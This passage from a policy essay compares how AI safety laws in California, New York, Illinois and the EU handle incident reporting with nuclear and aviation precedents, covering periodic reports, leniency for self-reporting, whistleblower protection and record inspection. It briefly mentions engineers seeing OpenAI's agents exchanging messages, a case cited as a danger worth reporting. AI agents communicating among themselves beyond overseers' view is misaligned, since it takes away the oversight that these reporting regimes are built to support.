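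**Periodic reports** would make a company file something whether or not it had found a problem, so officials could question an empty report. The state laws' quarterly summaries do not quite achieve this, because a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. New York's office at least has to agree to any other schedule, while California leaves that choice to the developer. Neither the nuclear nor the aviation rule relies on regular reports, so they offer little evidence for this approach. Boeing's 4,000 reports a year to the FAA suggest that a steady flow can also make the important ones hard to find. The main argument for periodic reports on AI is that there are so few developers that officials could read each report properly.

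Regulators also offer **leniency to companies that report their own violations**. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, the FAA normally closes a case without a civil penalty if a company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix. The NRC's enforcement policy is similar. A plant that finds and corrects a minor violation usually gets no citation, and a company that identifies a serious violation itself gets credit when the NRC sets the penalty.

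Leniency can go wrong if the regulator is too friendly. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although the airline kept flying the aircraft for another eight days. The FAA later proposed a penalty of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The programme's conditions were sound, but nobody had enforced the most important one, that the airline stop the violation.

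The state AI laws base the size of a penalty on the severity of the violation and do not mention credit for self-reporting. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission has said reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts that this principle will hold in practice. A promise of leniency would help most with failed safeguards, since a company that breaks its own framework is already liable under the state laws. It would help less with capability findings, because discovering that a model can help with a weapon breaks no law. There is no fine to waive, and the company's main concern is that the government will delay its product.

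**Protecting employees who report dangers** makes it riskier for a company to ignore what its staff have seen. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. In California, once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. New York's amended act has no comparable section.

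The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who saw OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May were perhaps running a training system and had no such responsibility, so they might have had to rely on general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report violations, so it is little help if the danger breaks no rule. By contrast, anyone can report a suspected nuclear defect to the NRC.

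The historical support for this reply is good. Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox, Dan Applegate at Convair and the Boeing employee who still wanted a bulletin in 2017 all saw a problem and put it in writing, and none of their warnings got outside the company in time. They might not have gone to the regulator even with a legal right to do so. Applegate may well have accepted his managers' decision not to pass the warning on. Employees also need to believe that the protection is real. After Chicago Bridge & Iron fired a supervisor who had spoken to a licensee, the NRC ordered changes at the company but withdrew the proposed fine.

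The last response is **inspection of records**, especially records of decisions not to report. The nuclear rule requires companies to keep files that the NRC can check, which allowed the agency to conclude, after inspecting Rosemount, that the company had failed for years to evaluate its leaking transmitters properly. Boeing, which had no such duty under the aviation rule, could not produce its analysis of the first broken MD-11 bearing. Inspectors also need a reason to open the files, and the 2011 audit found that the NRC's routine inspections did not require them to.

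Records help a regulator deal with a company that runs tests and then explains away the results. They help a little with a company that does not test, because the regulator can compare its records with those of other developers and ask why it has so few.

The EU code comes closest to this among the AI regimes. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, the results, and the key decisions in their risk assessments, all available to the AI Office on request. The states have nothing as strong. Even the Illinois audit covers only a developer's compliance with the section on safety frameworks and published reports, and not the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. The EU requirement also has a gap for unreleased models. Companies must keep the evaluation records for at least ten years after they put a model on the market, so that period never starts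 for a model that stays inside the company.
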